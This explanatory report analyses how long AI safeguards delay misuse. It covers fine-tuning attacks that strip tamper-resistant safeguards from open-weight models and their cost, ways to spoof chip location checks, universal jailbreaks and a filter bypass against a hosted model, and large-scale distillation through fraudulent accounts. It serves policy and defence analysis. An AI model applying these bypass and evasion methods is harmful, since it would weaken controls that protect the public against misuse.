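*TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) measures what happens during an attack as well as at the end. The researchers fine-tuned 11 models for 500 steps and tested them every 100. At each point they multiplied safety S, the share of hazardous biology questions the model got wrong, by capability C, its average accuracy on three general tests. The final score is the area under that product,

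∫ S(t) × C(t) dt

which they report on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that stays safe for 400 steps before collapsing thus gets more credit than one that fails at step 50. The product also penalizes a defense that works by ruining the model.

TAR came last with 0.145. The best protected Llama model scored 0.321 and an unprotected one 0.316, a difference too small to mean much with only 100 questions per test. TAR had a very high safety score of 0.917, but this means it answered only about 8% of the biology questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%. The most likely explanation is that it often failed to give a valid answer, which fits the formatting failures in TamperBench.

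The measure can't distinguish a model that has lost dangerous knowledge from one that never had much. Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini came first with 0.358, though it has no special defense against tampering. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully chosen, partly synthetic training data may explain the result, which would fit the success of filtering.

Both benchmarks rely mainly on fine-tuning, but an attacker may not need it. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* tested two methods that take very little computation on models with supposedly durable safeguards. On three sets of harmful requests, the success rate rose from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. Some defenses therefore held up fairly well, but resisting thousands of fine-tuning steps offers little protection if an attacker can bypass the safeguard without fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* criticizes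 measures of tamper resistance on the same grounds. Someone running a model on their own machine can change its prompts or internal activity far more easily than its weights.

Attacks that leave a model's weights unchanged don't always work. In TamperBench, one that alters the model's internal activity had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Such attacks can also extract less from a model trained on filtered data, because the attacker has to supply any fact the model never learned.

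### From steps to hours and money

Step counts sound impressive until one converts them into time. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or roughly six seconds per step. At a more cautious ten seconds, 300 steps take 50 minutes. The table also shows how long an attacker with a single machine would need to search as thoroughly as TamperBench did, with 40 runs one after another:

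| Steps withstood | One run | 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 11 minutes | 7 hours |
| 300 | 50 minutes | 33 hours |
| 500 | 83 minutes | 2.3 days |
| 5,000 | 14 hours | 23 days |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 46 days |

An attacker with 40 machines could do all the runs in the time one takes. On this scale, the change in TAR's abstract from thousands of steps to hundreds is a drop from hours to minutes or, at most, a few hours. TamperTest is designed to reward the difference between failing at step 50 and failing at step 400, which is less than an hour.

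The cost is also small. At $200 for 10,000 steps, 300 steps cost about $6. Larger models cost more to attack because the computation in each step grows with the number of weights in use. With the same batch size, attacking a model that used a trillion weights for every token would cost about $870 for 300 steps and $29,000 for 10,000. It is unclear whether a larger model would take the same number of steps to attack. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* says its author knew of no rigorous study of how resistance changes with model size, and treats this question as a crux for the whole approach.

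O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not a large amount, because anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the chips, software and expertise to run more. Leaving the machine on for another day costs little. They think the main obstacle may be getting good training data. The WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to make, and a set of truly dangerous instructions might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether obtaining the data is a serious obstacle, and say that removing a safeguard that resists thousands of steps may take only minutes and tens of dollars.

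A simple sum shows why the data matter more than the steps. An attacker's total time is roughly

T = P + k × n × s

where P is the time spent gathering data and learning to use it, k the number of attempts, n the number of steps in each, and s the seconds per step. Suppose preparation takes three weeks and the attacker needs five attempts of 300 steps at ten seconds each. The attempts add about four hours. A defense that withstands ten times as many steps raises this to 42 hours, which lengthens the whole project by about 7%. A defense that forces the attacker to collect twice as much specialist material could add three weeks.

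This also explains much of the difference between the two methods. An attacker can undo refusal training with a few examples of compliance, and even fine-tuning on harmless biology text defeated TAR, but undoing filtering requires the dangerous facts themselves, in a form the model can learn from. Filtering is therefore more likely to delay a lone amateur, but it would hardly delay the well-funded expert OpenAI had in mind when it tested gpt-oss.

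For attackers in between, the delay depends on how fast the price falls. If the necessary data cost $30,000 to assemble and that price halved every year, someone with $3,000 would have to wait 3.3 years. The one-year halving time is a guess, and AI may shorten it. OpenAI's testers used another model to produce some of their biology data, and an attacker could do the same.

Attackers may also come to need less skill. Choosing good settings and working out why a run failed used to take experience, and attacks don't always work the first time, as the failed runs in Qi and colleagues' experiments show. TamperBench now automates much of the search for settings. Developers can use it to test a model before release, but the same kind of software lets an attacker try many settings without understanding them.

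A safeguard, however hard it is to remove, doesn't delay anyone who can download an equally capable model without it. If a rival publishes such a model three weeks after Kimi K3.1 Pro and leaves the hacking material in, removing that material from Kimi K3.1 Pro delays attackers by at most three weeks. Few developers publish the information needed to estimate this delay for their own models. When the review was published in March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with fine-tuning attacks before release.

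## Hardware designs and security tests: controls built into AI chips

People need chips both to run downloaded weights and to train new models. The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, but once a foreign buyer has a chip, American officials cannot reliably track it. Hardware-enabled mechanisms could report a chip's location, stop it when a license runs out, or check what it is computing. By December 2026, only location checks had come into commercial use, so nearly all the delay from chip policy has come from ordinary export controls.

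### Locating a chip by signal delay

GPS is a poor way to track AI chips. Its signals often don't reach the inside of a data center, and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The report prefers to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge. The chip answers using a secret key stored inside it, which proves its identity, and the server times the round trip. The chip's distance d from the server then satisfies

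d ≤ v × t / 2

where t is the round-trip time and v the speed of the signal. Light in optical fiber travels about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 km away. It may be much closer, because cables wind and network equipment adds delay.

Suppose an exporter has sold chips to a data center in Seoul. The Chinese city of Qingdao is about 600 km away, so a signal through fiber would need at least 6 milliseconds to get there and back. A chip that answers a landmark in Seoul within 2 milliseconds is no more than 200 km away, so it can't be in Qingdao. The test is harder near a border. Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, so a chip in Gdansk would have to answer in under 1 millisecond to show it isn't in Kaliningrad.

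A slow answer proves very little about where a chip is. IAPS gives an average delay of 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly more than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. A regulator can therefore use a fast answer to clear a chip, but has to treat a slow one as a reason to investigate. More landmarks near the chips produce more fast answers. In measurements on rented chips, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) located an Nvidia B200 to within 79 km where landmarks were dense, and an older V100, whose nearest landmark was farther away, to within 298 km. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports mandatory checks, puts the median accuracy at about 60 miles, which is enough to tell most countries apart but not to identify a building.

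The method is harder to fool than GPS because nobody can make a signal travel faster than light. Autumn Dorsey, a former Heritage Foundation analyst, argues in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) that attackers can therefore only add delay, which makes the chip look suspicious. This holds only if the regulator calculates distance using the speed of light. Some systems instead estimate it from typical internet delays, which a private fiber line can beat. IAPS estimates that such a line from Kaliningrad to Gdansk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Attackers can also distort estimates that combine several landmarks. In one experiment that IAPS cites, added delays moved the apparent location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. In another, attackers who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted it by about 700 km.

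A fixed time limit at one nearby, well-guarded server is therefore safer than a calculated position on a map. The strictest version of the test assumes that signals travel at the speed of radio, about 300,000 km per second, which reduces the limit for Seoul from 6 milliseconds to 4. IAPS expects that perhaps more than half of the chips that are nearby would fail this version.

Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its secret key. Another computer near the landmark could then answer for a chip thousands of kilometers away. The paper proposes identifying each chip by its physical characteristics instead, and this method recognized chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. Nobody knows yet how well it would work with millions of chips, or against an owner trying to disguise one.

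Location checks don't require new chip hardware. Engineers have built a rudimentary prototype for Nvidia's H100, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), and Nvidia has since made its own tool, Fleet Intelligence. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool at "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The tool already monitors more than 100,000 chips, using server data and communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026).

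Nvidia gave no starting date and did not list the chips it would cover. Signed identity reports work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The many H100s already abroad would therefore have weaker checks or none. A location check also doesn't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company that rents chips in a Malaysian data center can train a model on them while every chip passes the location check.

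### Licenses that run out

A location check alone doesn't stop a smuggled chip from working. The new owner can disconnect it from the internet, and the regulator will learn only that it has stopped responding. An expiring license would make the chip itself less useful. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one version, in which the license is a cryptographic key that unlocks a set amount of computation. The chip tracks its use and, when the allowance runs out, shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until the operator gets a new key. The license provider can refuse a new key to an operator who can't show where the chip is.

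In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) designed a minimal licensing system that a manufacturer could install by updating a chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. The chip would have to reject firmware that the manufacturer hasn't approved, block a return to older versions without the license check, and keep a protected record of its license when the power is off. These security features are fairly common, and Petrie estimated that existing chips with all three could support licensing within a year. This is a design rather than a tested product, and Petrie expected later versions built into the hardware to be more secure.

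The more operations each license allows, the more a smuggler gains. An A100 running at full speed performs about 2.5 × 10^21 operations in 13 weeks. If each license allows that much, 1,000 stolen chips with fresh licenses could perform 2.5 × 10^24 operations before they stopped, two and a half times the limit on training runs in the treaty drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Weekly licenses would cut the total to 1.9 × 10^23. But honest owners would then need a new license from the provider every week, and a failure or political dispute could stop their data centers.

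*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that such firmware would reduce the number of working smuggled chips but would not replace export controls. A determined state could spend years trying to defeat the license check on chips in its possession, whereas a smuggler who wants to train a model within months would have to defeat it quickly.

### Checking what a chip is computing

A legally owned chip in an approved country can still train a model that a law or treaty prohibits. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that could check for such training. ARIA, a British agency that funds high-risk research, commissioned the work.

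The design adds a "guarantee processor" to each AI chip and puts both inside a secure enclosure. Suppose several governments agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. They write the rule as software that each side can inspect, and load it onto the guarantee processors, which monitor the chips' work and add up the computation in a training run. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes an "interlock-based" version, in which the guarantee processor controls the chip's data connections and can stop work that breaks the rule. If the run stays below the limit, the processor can issue a signed confirmation without revealing the model or its training data. Opening the enclosure can trigger a mechanism that disables or destroys the chip.

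The parties can update the rules, so the governments could lower the limit as training becomes more efficient, without replacing the chips. They would still have to agree on the new limit, and each would need to be sure that no rival could secretly change the software.

How secure a chip control must be depends on who is trying to defeat it. IAPS uses three categories of attacker from Aarne, Fist and Withers's 2024 work on secure chips. The first, which includes most American technology companies, will spend little on an attack and strongly wants to avoid being caught. The second, which includes shell companies, will spend much more but also wants to avoid detection. The third is a hostile government that may spend heavily and not care about being discovered. An ordinary software check may be enough for American companies, but a treaty between rival governments needs hardware that resists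 tampering for years in a hostile government's possession.

Published estimates of development time depend mainly on how much of the hardware has to change:

| Mechanism | What exists | Hardware needed | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location by signal delay | H100 prototype and Nvidia's own tool | Existing chips | As little as six months for a systematic rollout |
| Expiring license | Firmware design | Existing chips with common security features | Within a year |
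| Secure processor and enclosure added to a chip | Design | Add-on for existing chips | One to two years to develop, about a year to produce and fit |
| Mechanism built into the chip itself | Design | New silicon | Two to three years for a major design change |

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports the first and last estimates, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the one for add-on hardware. Most of these estimates come from people who favor the technology. They also leave out the time needed to agree on rules and to find chips already in use. Owners who intend to cheat won't hand over those chips for a refit.

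### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act is the main American proposal for such mechanisms. Representative Bill Huizenga and seven colleagues from both parties introduced the House version on May 15, 2025 (U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025)), and Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version the same month. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text on March 26, 2026, according to the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026).

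Supporters then tried to attach the act to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, the act looked likely to be included in a package of Senate amendments, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report posted by Senator Jim Banks's office. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the full House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate's version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

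On December 3, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed and that congressional leaders expected to release the final text within days. The Chip Security Act was therefore close to passage in early December but not yet law. Another bill in the package, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

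Under the committee's text of the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require security mechanisms on covered chips sent abroad (Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The mechanisms must allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, as far as practicable and with techniques feasible at the time. They can be software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, and periodic audits at the buyer's site would qualify. CBO also lists audits as a possibility, along with legal attestations and location trackers. If the department accepted audits alone, the act could take effect without adding a location check to any chip.

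CBO expects the department to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. Audits by so few people would probably have to be selective, while an automatic check could cover every chip connected to a network.

Rehman, who admits having no legal experience, thinks the word "periodic" could ruin the audits. If a buyer knows when the inspectors are coming, it can bring back missing chips or hide ones it shouldn't have, so the visits should be random or at very short notice. Rehman also thinks a year is too long; the original bill allowed 180 days.

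Advocates claim that the Chip Security Act forbids remote shutdown. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* cites a clause saying the law may not be construed as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". That wording, which predates the March amendments, is narrower than the claim. It would stop the Commerce Department from using the act to demand expiring licenses or chips that switch off in China, but wouldn't by itself stop a manufacturer from offering them.

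### Objections from Nvidia and the industry

Nvidia's public objection is that foreign customers may avoid American chips if they suspect that Washington can spy on them or shut down their chips. Chinese officials have already questioned the security of Nvidia's products. The Action Fund replies that a delay check can run in software controlled by the chip's owner, and that it can't read the data the chip is processing or switch the chip off. It adds that Nvidia's customers already monitor the temperature and power use of every chip. These replies answer the objection well for a location check alone, but not for an expiring license, which shuts the chip off when the license runs out.

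Industry groups have also argued that the technology is unproven and want a full feasibility review before any mandate. The Action Fund finds this circular, because companies can't test a system at global scale if they refuse to deploy it. Nvidia's own statements also weaken the objection. It acknowledged that reporting limited location data was technically feasible (AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*), and it privately told Representative Bill Foster that the bill's tracking requirements were doable, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarized by Newsroom America. Nvidia's requirement that foreign neoclouds use its own tool makes feasibility even harder to dispute, at least for the newest chips.

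Some data centers keep their machines off outside networks, so the machines can't respond to a landmark. The act would allow audits there instead. Cost is a weak objection to the location check. IAPS expected a basic system to cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. A higher estimate is $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 each. The top of that range is 0.5% of the $2.5 billion in smuggled sales that Dorsey cites.

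The industry's best remaining argument is that a mandate could drive buyers toward Huawei. Supporters answer that a country whose chips are traceable could receive more of them, and the bill's findings anticipate larger, streamlined shipments to more partners (ETO AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025)). Which effect is stronger depends on how good Huawei's chips are and how many it can make. For now, Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, so most buyers have no alternative to Nvidia.

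### Smuggled chips and China's compute gap

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence that AI chips were being diverted. On December 3, 2026, he acknowledged to senators that smugglers bring computers containing Nvidia chips into China. Estimates of the number of smuggled chips are rough. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* cites an estimate of 140,000 in 2024, worth $5 to 7 billion. A Financial Times investigation found a further $1 billion worth in three months of 2025. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026)).

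Even the 140,000 smuggled chips in the 2024 estimate could perform 10^25 FLOP in under three days at full speed if they were all in one place and each was only as fast as an A100. In practice, smugglers deliver them to many buyers, in shipments of a handful to about 10,000 chips.

A typical smuggler imports chips legally into a country such as Malaysia through a shell company, relabels them and ships them on to China. A location check would show within days that the chips had disappeared, but by then the buyer would have them and the shell company may be gone. The check would help investigators block the next shipment to the same network, but it would delay a Chinese developer only if officials acted on what they learned. It also would not cover chips that Nvidia never handled. Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC,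 according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

Despite the smuggling, China has much less computing power than the United States. According to the Action Fund, the United States has 75% of the world's AI supercomputing and China has 15%. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has abundant energy, but Huawei's best chips use more of it than Nvidia's to do the same work.

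Export controls on chips and on the machines that make them probably explain much of this gap, though American companies would have had a large head start without them. Location checks and licenses explain almost none of it, because manufacturers had barely deployed them. Export controls have also changed with the politics in Washington. Officials recently allowed case-by-case sales to China of Nvidia's H200, one generation behind Blackwell. In November 2026 they tightened the rules for five other countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, and restricted remote access to chips abroad.

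Comparing the largest data centers overstates China's disadvantage in training any single model. Many leading models take less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which about 40,000 A100s could perform in three months at full speed. Smugglers reportedly brought more than three times that many chips into China in 2024. A chip shortage should hurt Chinese companies more in running experiments and serving customers, because both can use as much compute as is available.

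### How long a tenfold gap lasts

A cap on chips would slow a rival that has a tenth of the leader's compute. With g again the yearly gain in training efficiency and r the yearly growth of the rival's compute, the rival matches the leader's current model after 1/log10(g × r) years:

| Yearly efficiency gain g | Rival's compute frozen | Rival's compute doubles yearly | Rival's compute grows 5 times yearly |
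|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 months | 20 months | 12 months |
| 3 | 25 months | 15 months | 10 months |
| 10 | 12 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| 50 | 7 months | 6 months | 5 months |

Compared with growth of 5 times a year, a cap that stopped the rival's growth would add 15 months at g = 3, but only five months at g = 10 and two at g = 50. With Horinger's 14-fold gap instead of a tenfold one, each period would be about 15% longer. The table assumes the rival learns better methods as fast as anyone else.

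Chip mechanisms would add only a part of this, because most of a rival's compute may be legal. If a share s of its chips is smuggled and a mechanism makes all of them useless, the rival falls behind by

log(1/(1 − s)) / log(g × r)

years. With g at 10 and compute growing 5 times a year, losing half its chips would delay the rival by about two months, and losing a tenth by about ten days. At g = 3 the delays are three months and two weeks. Nobody has published a reliable figure for s, which probably varies a lot between companies. The calculation also assumes a perfect mechanism, so these are upper limits for a developer that keeps growing at that rate.

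Stopping smuggling could matter more if legal supplies were frozen. With g at 10 and no growth in supply, a company that lost half its chips would fall about three and a half months behind. Location checks and export controls therefore work better together, because the checks keep smuggling from weakening the export limits.

Chips sold before a mechanism exists will keep working without it. Their share of the world's compute would shrink quickly if total AI compute continued to grow about 4.1 times a year, as Kumar and Manning assume in their forecast. If every chip sold after a given day had the mechanism, the older chips would provide about 24% of the total a year later and 6% after two years. But they would still be as fast as before, and if the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold each year (g = 10), they could after two years train a model that would have needed a hundred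 times as many chips on the day the mechanism arrived. An old stockpile therefore becomes less important for staying at the frontier but more useful for reproducing a particular dangerous capability.

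## Incidents and safeguard tests: access through a developer's servers

Chip controls and safeguards in published weights have to work even when an attacker has the chip or the weights. Structured access avoids this problem by keeping the model on the developer's servers, where users can only exchange messages with it. Filters on these services have still failed, rivals have used the services to copy models, and thieves have stolen access. The developer could often repair at least part of the damage.

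### What the developer keeps

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured access*, says a developer needs to restrict how people use a model and stop them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse engineering the model. A cloud service does both better than software on the user's own machine.

On a typical service, each request comes from an account that the developer can identify, at least by its payment details and network address. Small AI models called classifiers check the request and the answer, and block anything that looks dangerous. The developer may also store the exchange and later look for suspicious patterns across many accounts. It can ban users who misuse the model, and if it finds a weakness in the classifiers, it can retrain them, which protects every copy of the model in use. As a last resort, it can withdraw the model.

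Anthropic offers access in several grades:

| Grade | Example | Who can use it | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | Fable 5.2 | Any customer in a supported country | Filters that block or limit help with hacking and biology |
| Vetted access | Mythos 5.2 | Security teams and life scientists who pass a check | Fewer filters, and data kept for 30 days by default |
| Selected partners | Mythos Preview | About 50 organizations in April 2026, with about 150 more added in June | Monitoring that doesn't block requests |

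Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, so they differ only in their safeguards and who gets access. On one test of scientific work, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. The filters therefore hindered legitimate users very little on that test, though they could hinder a security researcher much more.

Mythos Preview had the narrowest release. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave it only to partners in its Project Glasswing program, to give the software industry time to prepare. Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Project Glasswing*, a set of notes on the model's documentation, explains that classifiers monitored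 for misuse but did not block the partners from using the model's hacking skills.

On June 2, Anthropic said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release a Mythos-class model to everyone (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with much stronger filters. The public had waited nine weeks for the general abilities of a Mythos-class model, and only vetted users have officially had the full hacking abilities since.

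### Users who get past the filters

A universal jailbreak gets past a model's safeguards for a wide range of forbidden requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that the institute found one for every system whose safeguards it tested. The answers obtained this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

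The effort needed to defeat safeguards varied widely. For requests about biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to defeat one leading model, using a weakness that was already public. Another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a new method. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer. This 40-fold increase comes from only two models, though, and other recent systems were still defeated by simple, widely known methods. Safeguards were usually weaker outside biology. More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack, and capability explained only about 10% of the differences in robustness. Robustness depended on how much work the developer had put into its defenses.

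Fable 5 did better in the tests before its release in June 2026. Anthropic, the American and British governments and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). These hours aren't directly comparable with the institute's seven hours, because they were split among many testers and much of the concern was about hacking rather than biology. Anthropic also expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak.

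Three days after the release, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a narrower way past the filters. They had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched off both models for everyone.

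Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the weakness was minor, because every older or weaker model the company tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. The change also made the filters more likely to block harmless requests during ordinary programming. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic on the model (Fortune, 2026), so the repair may have taken less time than the negotiations.

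Switching the model off took hours, and the repair reached every user at once. If a company had instead published the weights of Fable 5 on June 9, anyone who had downloaded them could have kept using the bypass.

How much a repair helps depends on how fast the developer finds the problem. Suppose attackers need *a* days to find a new bypass after the last one closes, and the developer needs *r* days to notice it and repair the filters. Some bypass is then open for a share of the time equal to

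r / (a + r)

Detecting a bypass faster can matter more than strengthening the filter. If attackers need one day to find a bypass, about the effort the institute reported for the stronger of its two models, and the developer takes two weeks to fix it, a bypass is available 93% of the time. If finding one takes 2,000 hours of work, ten experts working eight hours a day need 25 days. A bypass is then available 36% of the time if the fix takes two weeks, and 4% if it takes one day. But if the developer overlooks the problem for eleven months, as Anthropic did with the gap in its filters that it disclosed in August, a bypass is available 93% of the time even when finding one takes 25 days.

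Anthropic is drafting a scale with other companies to decide which bypasses to fix first. The scale is based on how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms the problem.

Some misuse gets through without any bypass, because the filter can't determine who is asking or why. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a newly registered account that a reseller shared among more than a dozen customers. One of them spent about an hour using Opus 5 to draft a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, at a laboratory associated with a foreign state. Anthropic had designed its biology filter to keep novices from making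 known weapons, but this was expert research that could serve medicine or a weapons program. The company concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biology abilities only to users it has checked.

### Rivals who train on the answers

A service's answers also give rivals material for distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges (Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026)). By September it was accusing seven companies, and its figures for five of them were much larger:

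| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges attributed to it |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, twelve times the February total, though part of the increase may come from better detection. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, gave the customers Claude's answers, and kept the exchanges for training.

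The campaigns are hard to spot because each account can look ordinary. In a letter to American lawmakers described by Lawfare, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5 to more than 25,000 accounts linked to Alibaba. That is an average of about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could exceed. The activity was more conspicuous at the peak of the Alibaba-linked campaign, when about 3,500 accounts were sending almost 3 million requests a day, or more than 800 each.

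Other American developers report similar campaigns. Google described one with over 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, according to Computer Weekly. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports an operation to extract the private reasoning that its models produce before they answer, first seen in early July. OpenAI linked part of the operation to Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) noted that it offered no hard evidence (*OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*). When the White House first accused Moonshot in July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*).

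In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) went further, naming six companies and calling distillation the core of their strategy. Parts of the advisory are careless. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025, months before GPT-5. It also lists one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download, among those Moonshot distilled.

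The advisory adds that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Because of the suspension in June, Fable 5 was available for only about 18 days before K3 launched on July 16. If the claim is right, a rival can train on a new model's answers within weeks. But Fable 5 is unlikely to account for most of K3's ability, given such a short period.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American accusations after K3's release, in a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. It said the charges lacked any evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones to be copies. This argument is weak because distillation is one way to catch up quickly. The charge of a double standard is stronger, because Elon Musk testified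 in a California court that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models to train Grok.

Outsiders can't check most of the attributions. Anthropic bases its attributions on network addresses, account data that matched the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff, and reports from other companies. It also has a commercial interest in restrictions on Chinese rivals. The exact totals and how much the copied answers improved the Chinese models are therefore much less certain than the copying itself.

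Developers can stop a campaign but can't take back the answers it has already collected. New accounts replaced the ones Anthropic banned, and when it closed one group of nearly 5,000, Alibaba quickly moved to another. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic now shows customers only a summary of Claude's reasoning, which is less useful for training, and can demand proof of identity from suspicious accounts. The American agencies recommend subtly changing the answers sent to suspected distillers, but this could harm honest customers suspected by mistake. A rival can also avoid the developer altogether by buying other people's conversations with the model, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*,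 describes this method as much harder to stop than a direct attack.

Filters give some protection. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to collect examples of Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of the filters, and moved to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which it thought were less well protected. A strong safeguard at one company may therefore only send a distiller to a competitor. Anthropic also found in its own experiments that blocking dangerous answers is not enough, because copying a model's general reasoning can help another model gain dangerous biology or hacking skills even if the copied exchanges contain little about either subject.

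Restricting who can use a model seems to work better. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only vetted organizations can use. But Fable 5 shares Mythos 5's underlying model, so a rival with data from Fable 5 may already have copied some of Mythos 5's reasoning.

### Stolen keys and stolen weights

Thieves can steal access to a model or the model itself. Programs connect to a model with an API key, a secret code that identifies the paying customer. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters hacking group stole such keys while breaking into software companies. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain.

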